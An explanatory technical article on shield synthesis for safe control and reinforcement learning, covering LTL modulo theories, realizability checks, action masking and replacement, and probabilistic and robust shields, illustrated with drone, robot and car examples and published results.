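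The plant must also be able to carry out the command. In the driving example, a car must slow to below 0.1 m/s as soon as another vehicle is less than 4 metres away, and stay stopped for two seconds. When Wu and colleagues injected a sudden acceleration at an intersection, the shield kept the simulated car stationary while the other vehicle passed. A real car needs time to brake, but the specification contains no braking limit, so its proof cannot show that the car will stop in time.

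A guarantee on signals therefore protects the plant if the signals are commands the actuators can follow and a separate argument shows that those commands keep the plant safe. Shields for continuous motion, such as those for a braking car, include a model of the plant in the synthesis.

### LTL modulo theories

The method of Wu and colleagues handles only linear constraints on real numbers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) generalises it. LTL modulo theories extends linear temporal logic (LTL), whose variables are only true or false, with comparisons from a mathematical theory, such as integer or real arithmetic.

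One of their examples has an integer input x and an integer output y:

1. If x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step.
2. If x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

There are infinitely many inputs, but the shield only needs to know which combinations of truth values it can still produce after each one. This divides the inputs into three classes:

| Input | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
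|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| x = 9 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x ≥ 10 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

The method, called Boolean abstraction, turns the table into an ordinary LTL formula in which the environment picks a row and the system picks a possible entry. Existing synthesis tools can solve this formula, and it has a winning strategy exactly when the original does. At run time, a solver turns the chosen entry back into a number.

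Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the controller proposes 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs are legal. At the fifth step, rule 1 requires y > 9 because the previous input was 5, and rule 2 requires y ≤ 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both.

Synthesis is faster if the algorithm drops rows that leave the system extra choices. An adversarial environment would choose x = 9 over x ≤ 8 because 9 leaves the system fewer options, so the algorithm can drop the row for x ≤ 8. The shield remains safe but interferes more. At x = 0, the shield may replace a harmless y = 2 with −1 because it treats the input as if it were 9.

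The solver can also look for the safe value closest to the controller's proposal. A closest value always exists for integers, but may not for real numbers. If the safe set is y > 9 and the controller proposes 9, then for every safe value there is another closer to 9. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore accept any safe value whose distance from the proposal is within a chosen tolerance of the infimum.

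On the 13 rule sets from 2019, they report an average of 0.157 milliseconds to compute an output, against 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. This comparison overstates the gain. The older figures are within 10 microseconds of the sum of the prediction and solving times that Wu and colleagues published, but the older method needs only about 0.27 milliseconds on average when the prediction succeeds. The two sets of times also probably come from different computers.

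The second experiment used GridWorld, in which a learned agent crosses a grid with obstacles. Rodríguez and colleagues added noise to the agent's position to make it continuous, and trained 500 agents. None had a collision rate of zero. For the ten agents they report in detail, the shield reduced the collision rate from 1–6 per cent to zero, and no agent's success rate fell. The run-time overhead was 182 to 251 per cent, so a shielded run took roughly three times as long as an unshielded one.

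The GridWorld shield forbids collisions only at the next step. That is enough for an agent without momentum, but not for the car approaching a wall.

### Specifications with no shield

Changing a specification's variables from real numbers to integers can make a shield impossible. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the rules "if x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step" and "if x ≥ 2, then y < x". Suppose the variables are integers and the environment plays x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, but there is no such integer. Logicians call such a specification unrealizable. The same rules are realizable for real numbers, because the system can always play y = 1.5.

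Their tool explains such failures by searching for a short sequence of inputs that leads to a violation whatever the outputs are. It copies the rules for one step, then two, then three, and each time uses a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation. Sometimes the environment can do so only by reacting to earlier outputs, and the explanation is then a small decision rule instead of a fixed sequence. If the search allows such reactions, a finite number of steps is enough to reveal any unrealizable safety specification, although the solver may not finish for every theory.

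### A robot that must always have a safe action

Realizability is especially important for robots, which may have no harmless default action. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) define a proper shield as one that can return an action satisfying the specification for every observation and every state of the shield's memory. They check that a shield meets this condition before deployment.

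Their main test is a robot that drives to a target through unknown obstacles. The robot has 23 lidar beams, which measure distances in fixed directions about 15 degrees apart. At each step it turns and then moves in a straight line, and the specification includes this motion. If a beam measures distance l at angle θ after the turn, the obstacle is l|cos θ| to the side and l|sin θ| ahead. If the sideways distance is at most half the robot's width, the robot must stop short of the obstacle. Another rule forbids turns when nearby readings are too small. Because the rules use the robot's predicted position, they constrain its next state as well as the command.

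Motion is difficult to specify in general because the natural formula, which sets the new position equal to the previous position plus the previous action, refers to earlier values. Such references make realizability undecidable, so a check might never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid them by dividing space into finitely many regions and specifying that if position plus action lies in a region now, the robot will be in that region at the next step. This works only if the motion is predictable and the rules depend on finitely many regions.

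They use this approach for a rule against loops. A robot forbidden to hit obstacles can end up turning back and forth in front of one forever, so the shield remembers recent positions and actions and forbids repeating an action in the same place. If the memory is long and the actions are divided into only a few cells, this rule can forbid every action. With a memory of 100 steps and 3 action cells, the shield ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never did, but the realizability check still found a state without a safe action. The check covers all states, so that state may be very rare or unreachable for the shielded robot.

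Kim and colleagues tested five agents, including a well-trained one and a copy of it without lidar data:

| Agent | Result | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained | Success | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Well-trained | Collision | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without lidar | Success | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |
| Without lidar | Collision | 78% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

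The shield still received lidar data when the agent did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to gaps between the beams. At 1 metre, neighbouring beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so the lidar can miss a narrow post between them. The shield always had an action that satisfied its rules, but the rules covered only obstacles that the lidar had detected.

In a second environment, four simulated agents had to cross a shared space while keeping their distance, and the shield knew all their positions. The shield cut the collision rate from 35–49 per cent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 per cent to at least 93 per cent. The unshielded agents had never been trained to avoid each other, so this comparison overstates how much the shield would improve on a competent controller. In the navigation task, a constrained learning method that penalises collisions during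 training still left collision rates of 5 to 9 per cent.

Finding the closest safe action can take too long, so the shield sets a time limit for the optimiser and, if it runs out, uses any safe action that a second solver finds. The second solver has no stated time limit, and Kim and colleagues list real-time operation as an open problem.

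## Two delivery drones: shields during reinforcement learning

The shields in the previous sections mostly guarded finished controllers. A shield can also guard a neural network during training, when the network makes the most mistakes.

Reinforcement learning trains a network over many episodes, each of which might be one delivery flight. At every step the network observes the state s and picks an action a, then receives a reward r and observes the next state s′. Training aims to maximise the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

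An estimate improves only if the network tries the action, so during training the network must explore by picking actions that it does not yet rate highly, often at random. This exploration is dangerous. Suppose a drone flies beside a wall for 100 steps, one of its four actions leads into the wall, and it picks a random action in 5 per cent of steps. Even if all its other choices are safe, it has about a 72 per cent chance of hitting the wall at least once. A penalty for crashing does not help at first, because the network receives the penalty only after a crash.

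### A second drone as the adversary

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a shield on a grid with buildings and two drones. The first drone learns to carry packages to a target cell. It gains reward at the target, loses reward for a collision, and loses a little at every step, so short routes score best. The shield's model is a safety game in which the second drone tries to hit the first.

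The researchers computed a pre-shield with Tempest, a shield synthesis tool. At each step, the pre-shield lists the moves that keep the first drone in the winning region, and the network chooses among them. The researchers trained the network with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that accepts this list. PPO is a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps.

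As with the car and the wall, the shield accounts for later moves. For example, it keeps the first drone out of a dead-end alley one cell wide if the second drone could follow and trap it there.

Over five training runs, the unshielded drone collided during training but eventually learned to avoid the other drone, while the shielded drone had no collisions. Both ended with about the same reward, but the shielded drone reached it much sooner. The researchers attribute this to the shield, which handles the hard part of the task, dodging the second drone, and leaves the network to learn only the route.

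The guarantee holds for any route the second drone takes, as long as that drone moves as the model allows. It does not cover delivery, because a hostile second drone could hover over the target forever and the shield would keep the first drone away.

### The first shields for learning agents

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields from digital circuits to reinforcement learning. The traffic light shield needed only a specification, but their method also uses an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the environment might do, and solves a safety game built from both. As with Wu and colleagues' relaxation automaton, behaviour that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the shield, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

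One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it may close again. The level could reach 100 litres from 94 but only 99 from 93, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Wu and colleagues included the same limit in the specification for their water tank, whereas here the synthesis algorithm derived it from the model of the tank.

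| Task | What the shield prevents | Synthesis time | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, but only one shielded variant found the best route |
| Simulated car circling a block | Crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
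| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early | not reported | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry and rapid valve switching | under 1 s | Optimal policy reached sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The shield needed to know only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's full state. Such a small input keeps synthesis fast, but a coarse abstraction also makes a shield more cautious because it allows the environment more moves.

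### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how they change the agent's action.

Masking, which pre-shields use, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If π(a|s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, the masked probability of a safe action a is π(a|s) divided by the total probability of all safe actions. Replacement substitutes another action when the network proposes an unsafe one. The substitute can be a random safe action or come from a fail-safe controller, such as one that brakes. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the network proposes.

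Suppose a drone can fly at 1, 2 or 3 m/s and only 3 m/s is unsafe:

| Method | Probability of 1 m/s | Probability of 2 m/s | Probability of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe speed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replacement by the slowest speed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Masking preserves the network's relative preferences among the safe speeds. Random replacement evens out the probabilities, which encourages exploration. Projection moves all the unsafe probability to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the network with almost no safe actions to choose from.

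Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because there are infinitely many and they cannot be listed. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole range of actions to the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The method also changes commands that were already safe, so 0.3 becomes 0.12. It requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the true safe range is −0.4 to 0.9, the method can use only −0.4 to 0.4.

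The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Masking checks every action, so its computation grows linearly with the number of actions. A fail-safe controller only has to supply one safe action. Projection solves an optimisation problem, and it needs a fallback because small rounding errors can leave that problem without a solution.

Masking also requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, whereas post-shields, which use replacement or projection, work with any algorithm. To keep the executed action closer to the network's output, Alshiekh and colleagues let the network output a ranking of actions, and the post-shield executes the first safe one. In the 15 × 9 grid, only the variant with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe ones found the best route.

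### A comparison on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All the methods used the same precomputed invariant set, so they differed only in how they intervened. The researchers trained five learning algorithms ten times each.

The table gives the average reward after training for PPO, TD3 and SAC, three algorithms with continuous actions. Higher rewards are better. The percentages are the share of steps at which the shield changed the action. The paper's reward formula gives only positive values, so the negative results probably use a shifted scale.

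| Algorithm | No shield | Random replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Masking scored −0.43 with PPO, below all the other shields, but −0.16 with TD3, above all of them.

Every shielded controller had a safety violation value of zero, while the unshielded controllers in the table had values between 0.94 and 0.96. The paper does not define the unit, but these values and the low rewards suggest that the unshielded controllers had barely learned the task. The experiment is therefore more useful for comparing shields than for judging how a shield affects a competent controller.

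Averaged over all five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it is also easy to implement, and they advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable optimisation problem. But the ranking depends on the algorithm, and with PPO, random replacement did worse than projection. Fail-safe replacement and projection differed by only 0.04 with PPO, and each had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the difference is weak evidence that either method is better. A second task, an inverted pendulum, showed smaller differences.

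### Which action should get the credit

When a shield changes an action, the network has proposed one action and the plant has executed another. The learning algorithm has to decide which of the two earned the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four rules:

| Rule | Action that the algorithm updates | Reward it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The proposed action | The reward received |
| Penalty | The proposed action | The reward received minus a penalty |
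| Safe action | The executed action | The reward received |
| Both | Each of them | With a penalty for the proposed action, without one for the executed action |

Suppose the drone proposes to fly into its neighbour and the shield makes it wait. Under the naive rule, the network learns that the collision course is worth as much as waiting, so it has no reason to stop proposing that course. Such proposals are harmless only while the shield is active. A penalty discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee that the trained network will avoid unsafe proposals. The shield must therefore stay in place after training under either rule.

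The quadrotor results support crediting the executed action only for some algorithms, although *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends it and it seems natural because that action produced the reward. PPO is an on-policy method, so it assumes that its training data come from the network's current action probabilities, and a substituted action breaks that assumption. With random replacement, PPO with discrete actions scored −0.42 when it credited the executed action, −0.13 under the naive rule and −0.11 with a penalty. TD3 is an off-policy method, which can learn from actions chosen by something other than the current network, and it scored −0.18, −0.19 and −0.21 in the same order.

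The penalty rule gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using it where possible, and crediting the executed action only when the learning method is off-policy. They warn that in other tasks, a badly chosen penalty could train the network to avoid interventions instead of completing them.

### When learning still converges

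Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, if training meets certain conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such a proof still applies with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. In that combined process, an unsafe action simply has the effect of its replacement. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, and the shield replaces a with b with probability ρ(b|s), the new transition probability for an unsafe action is

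T′(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ρ(b|s) · T(s, b, s′).

The argument holds only if the replacement probabilities stay constant, because a shield that becomes stricter or looser during training changes the process that the network is learning.

The network's input must also include the shield's internal state if that state affects the outcome of an action. In the 9 × 9 grid, the robot may stay on a bomb for two steps but not three, so the shield counts the steps and allows the "stay" command at first but blocks it later. A network that receives only the robot's position cannot distinguish the two cases. A shield for a simple rule such as "never hit a wall" often needs no such memory.

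Even when both conditions hold, the algorithm converges to the best behaviour the shield permits, and an overcautious shield may exclude the best safe behaviour. Deep neural networks generally lack a convergence proof even without a shield, so for them the argument shows only that a fixed shield does not change the type of learning problem.

### Why a shield can speed up or slow down learning

A shield can speed up learning because the network has fewer actions to explore and fewer episodes end in crashes. This helps most when rewards are rare. If a drone earns a reward only at the target, an unshielded drone may crash many times before first reaching it. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, shielded training started with higher rewards than unshielded training and converged about as fast or faster.

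Part of the gain can come from extra updates rather than safer exploration. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid experiments, when the network proposed an unsafe action, the algorithm could update at least two actions in one step, and up to four if the network had ranked three. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

A shield can also slow learning. Crashes and near-crashes provide data about how the plant moves, and a shielded network never trains on that data. When the shield replaces an action, the network also gets no data on what the original action would have done. If the shield is too strict, it may block states that would have led the network to a better route.

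How much a shield helps also depends on the task. The two-drone task suits a shield because avoiding collisions is the main difficulty. In Seaquest, the agent also has to collect divers and fight enemies, and the shield did not change its learning performance.

### Building a shield in Python

The two-drone shield required a formal model and a specialised tool, and most reinforcement learning researchers work with neither. Tempest runs from the command line, and users had to load its output into their own training programs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments.

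The user supplies a symbolic model written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. The model describes the environment with a few variables and rules, such as "if the drone is at x = 3 and moves east, x becomes 4". The user also supplies a safety property and a risk threshold, which is zero for an absolute guarantee. Tempestpy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. At run time, a small program called a wrapper sits between the network and the environment and either masks unsafe actions or replaces them.

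The wrapper also needs a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If a simulator reports a drone's position as 3.7 and 1.2 metres and the model has cells one metre wide, the function returns x = 3 and y = 1. The function is easy to write when the observation contains the coordinates, but much harder when it is a camera image. A mistake in the function has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

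Pranger and Könighofer automate the modelling for one family of environments. Their MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, commands that sometimes repeat, and other moving agents. It generates the PRISM model from the environment, so the model matches the environment and the user does not have to write a mapping function. A shielded training run then consists of generating the model, computing the shield and adding the wrapper.

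In one of their tests, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary on a patrol route. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step. With a risk threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it well, and its reward stayed low. But the unshielded drone in the two-drone task did learn eventually, so the benefit of a shield depends on how hard it is to learn to avoid the danger.

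In the second test, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents rarely slipped in, but it still happened because the shields allowed a small risk.

Tempestpy removes most of the programming work, but outside MiniGridSafe the user still has to write the model and the mapping function. Tempestpy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use more compact representations and to add automatic translation for robot simulators.

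### Several shielded drones

In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues (2019) consider a warehouse where no two drones may be in the same row, fly too close together or charge at the same time. Their central shield is a post-shield that reads every drone's command and corrects some of the commands if together they would break a rule.

A central shield often has several possible corrections. If two of three drones head for the same row, redirecting either one is enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues assign a penalty to each correction, such as the number of drones whose commands it changes. The shield minimises the worst-case total penalty until it no longer has to override any drone. Because such a shield might redirect the same drone every time, they also define fair shields, which spread the corrections across the drones.

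A central shield needs a large model. If each drone can be in 100 places, every additional drone makes the model 100 times larger. The shield must also receive every drone's command in time. Decentralized shields avoid these problems by giving each drone its own shield, but they are difficult to construct. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that automatically building separate components that jointly satisfy a specification is undecidable for most communication structures.

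Compositional shields use assume-guarantee reasoning to keep the models small. Each drone's shield guarantees certain behaviour, and the other shields are designed assuming that behaviour. In the two-drone task, a shield on the second drone could guarantee that it never enters the first drone's row. The first drone's shield would then no longer have to treat its neighbour as an attacker and could allow more moves. However, the first shield's guarantee would fail if the second drone flew without its shield.

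## A drone in wind: shields that bound the probability of failure

A shield computed from a safety game treats every gust of wind as an opponent's move. The second demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the drawback of this caution. A drone must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and at every step the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone in that direction.

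The drone's shortest route runs through a gap between buildings. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a gust, the probability of a gust at all 20 steps is 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26. A worst-case shield gives this sequence the same weight as calm air.

The researchers therefore computed pre-shields that allow a crash probability of up to ε within 20 steps. With ε = 0, the shield is the worst-case shield limited to 20 steps.

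| Threshold ε | Route learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest, close to the buildings | Relatively high crash risk |
| 0.03 or 0.05 | Through the gap, slightly further from the buildings | Faster learning and more reward than with no shield or ε = 0 |
| 0 | Around the building | Lower final reward |

A threshold of 0.03 blocks every action that a single gust could turn into a crash, because such an action has a risk of at least 0.05. Two gusts in a row have a probability of only 0.0025, so the shield can still allow a route on which a crash would require both.

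The horizon has to be finite because, with a constant unavoidable risk at every step, the probability of a crash eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the drone has a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 1,000 steps.

### The risk of an action

The model is now a Markov decision process (MDP) with transition probabilities P(s, a, s′). Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that any behaviour can achieve from state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. If s is not unsafe and no steps remain, it equals 0. Otherwise,

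x(s, h) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1).

The risk of an action is the sum inside the minimum, and the shield allows the action if this risk is at most ε. The computation starts at h = 0 and works upwards, in time linear in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

The risk of an action is therefore the probability of failure if the drone behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a passage is three cells long and every move that starts inside it has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wall. A drone in the first cell can turn back at a risk of 0.05. If it flies on, it reaches the middle cell, which is two moves from either exit and has a minimal risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. Flying on from the first cell has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0975, or about 0.143. With ε = 0.05, the shield lets the drone enter the passage, because it could still turn back, but then blocks it from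 flying on.

In some states, no action meets the threshold. With ε = 0.03, this is true everywhere inside the passage. The drone can reach such a state even if the model is correct, because an action with a low average risk may have an unlikely outcome from which every action is too risky. The shield needs a fallback for these states, which can be a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available.

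### Small risks add up

With ε = 0.05, the drone can repeatedly enter the passage and turn back, and each excursion passes the shield's check. Ten excursions fit into 20 steps, and the probability of a crash during them is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same weakness with two actions, A and B. Action A is safe, B fails with probability 0.1, and the total risk over four steps should not exceed 0.1. The shield allows B at each step because the controller could choose A from then on. A controller that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 0.34.

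The shield could instead record that the controller has used B and block it afterwards. The article describes such methods as hard to compute and conservative, since they restrict the controller because of past risks that did no harm. Forbidding B altogether would work here, but in other cases a rule like that can leave a state with no permitted action. The researchers therefore chose the per-step threshold and accepted that it does not limit the risk over the whole run.

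A related design, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a shield that allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the minimal risk in that state. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks up to 0.02. This limits unnecessary danger at each step, but Heck and colleagues show that it does not bound the total risk either.

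Per-step checks made large models practical. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) with handling environments with billions of states. The shield's model can leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' abstractions. However, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) objects that the 2020 method gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and can violate the safety requirement in practice.

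### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number q to the state, which they call the safety level. It is the largest failure probability still permitted from that point on, and it works like a budget. The run starts with q = p, the limit for the whole run. At each step, the network chooses an action and also assigns a level α(s′) to every possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

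1. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
2. Each α(s′) is at least β(s′), an upper bound on the minimal probability of failure from s′.

These conditions bound the total risk. By the first condition, the average level over all possible runs never exceeds p. An unsafe state has β = 1, so every run that has failed has a level of 1, and all other runs have a level of at least 0. The fraction of runs that have failed is therefore at most the average level, which is at most p.

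Now suppose p = 0.2 in the example with actions A and B. If the controller uses B, the 10 per cent of runs that fail use up 0.1 of the 0.2 budget. The remaining 0.1 is spread over the other 90 per cent of runs, so each has a level of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. A second use of B lowers the level to (0.111 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.012. That is too low for the controller to take B a third time with certainty, but it may still take B with a probability of about 12 per cent. The total risk is then 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.012, which is 0.2 before rounding. With p = 0.1, the first use of B would use up the whole budget.

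The usual way to calculate β is value iteration, which repeats the recursion until the values settle. It approaches them from below, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. An upper bound that is slightly too high reduces the reward somewhat but keeps the guarantee.

If β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best policy that satisfies the limit without one. The budget does make the state and action spaces larger, which can slow learning. The researchers tested this cost in six environments:

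| Environment | States | Limit on failure probability | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 each |
| Pacman with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent, trained with PPO, stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the four bomb and bridge tasks, it reached a reward of 1 or almost 1, the value of a successful run. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that build a safety constraint into the learning algorithm, learned to respect the constraint but earned clearly less reward than the shielded agent.

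Unshielded PPO usually learned slightly faster, and much faster on the bridge tasks, where it took the direct route. The shield rules out that route. A move on the bridge grid goes in a random wrong direction 4 per cent of the time, so a step with lava on one side has a 1.3 per cent chance of ending in the lava. One such step exceeds the 1 per cent limit for the whole run, so the shielded agent has to find a longer route.

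### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

A shield from a safety game is both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot, in general, be both when the permitted failure probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

Their argument also applies to the drone. Suppose a gust takes it to the left or the right of a building with equal probability. Each side has a safe route and a short cut with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and the limit on the risk of a crash over the whole run is 5 per cent. A policy that takes the short cut only on the left, or only on the right, has a total risk of 5 per cent and meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 10 per cent and exceeds it.

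When the drone is on the left and the network proposes the short cut, the shield has no information about what the network would have done on the right. Allowing the short cut on both sides permits an unsafe policy, but blocking it on either side interferes with a safe one.

Heck and colleagues construct several compromises:

| Shield | Short cut on the left | Short cut on the right | Highest total risk |
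|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 10% |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0% |
| Saturated (one example) | allowed | blocked | 5% |

The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on the path not taken, and the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield, so allowing some risk brought no practical benefit. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy.

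Saturated shields always exist, but there is no general algorithm that computes one directly. Heck and colleagues approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adding recorded choices one at a time. They keep each addition only if the worst policy the shield then allows still meets the limit. They can also add choices during operation, but only between runs. If the shield changed as soon as the drone proposed a short cut, it would allow the left one in runs that go left and the right one in runs that go right, for a total risk of 10 per cent. The main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large record of past choices.

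The budget method avoids this dilemma by requiring the network to divide the budget before the gust, for example by assigning a level of 0.1 to one side and 0 to the other. The shield then enforces that division. A finished controller that outputs only actions does not supply these levels, so another component would have to choose them.

### When the wind is not 5 per cent

All these guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model. If the model assumes gusts in 5 per cent of steps but they actually occur in 10 per cent, an action that one gust makes fatal is twice as risky as the shield calculates, and an action that takes two gusts to become fatal is four times as risky.

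Engineers usually have to estimate such probabilities from data. If they record 5 gusts in 100 steps, the estimate is 5 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. With 50 gusts in 1,000 steps, the interval still runs from 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. A shield based only on the estimate does not account for this uncertainty.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from the intervals instead. Their model is a robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. The minimal risk becomes

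x(s) = min_a max_P Σ_s′ P(s′) · x(s′),

where P ranges over the probability distributions that fit the intervals for s and a. The method keeps the risk budget, but the first budget condition must now hold for the worst of these distributions.

The result involves two probabilities. The limit p applies to runs of the controller. The confidence level, 95 per cent in the experiments, applies to the sampling. If the researchers repeated the whole data collection many times, at least 95 per cent of the repetitions would produce intervals that all contain the true probabilities. The limit on failures is guaranteed only in those cases.

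Samples alone also cannot prove that an event is impossible. A drone that has not drifted north in 1,000 steps may still do so in the next one. The method therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for every transition that can occur.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more samples, the robust shields met the limit, and their reward approached that of a shield built from the true model. Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when samples were scarce. The measured safety rates are a weak check because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A controller that fails in 5 per cent of episodes would pass all 15 in 46 per cent of evaluations.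 The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than the test runs.

### Shields from fixed datasets and logs

An operator may have only old flight records rather than a simulator that can supply more samples. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such a fixed dataset. They too replace each estimated probability with an interval and assume the worst case, and they require a list of the possible transitions. Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simple but loose for rare events. With 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the interval extends about 13.6 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 5 per cent has an upper bound of nearly 19 per cent.

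Their shield applies a threshold to each action and does not count past risk, so small risks can add up as they did in the passage. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others within a chosen margin of it. The formal guarantee does not cover this fallback, because the proof assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold.

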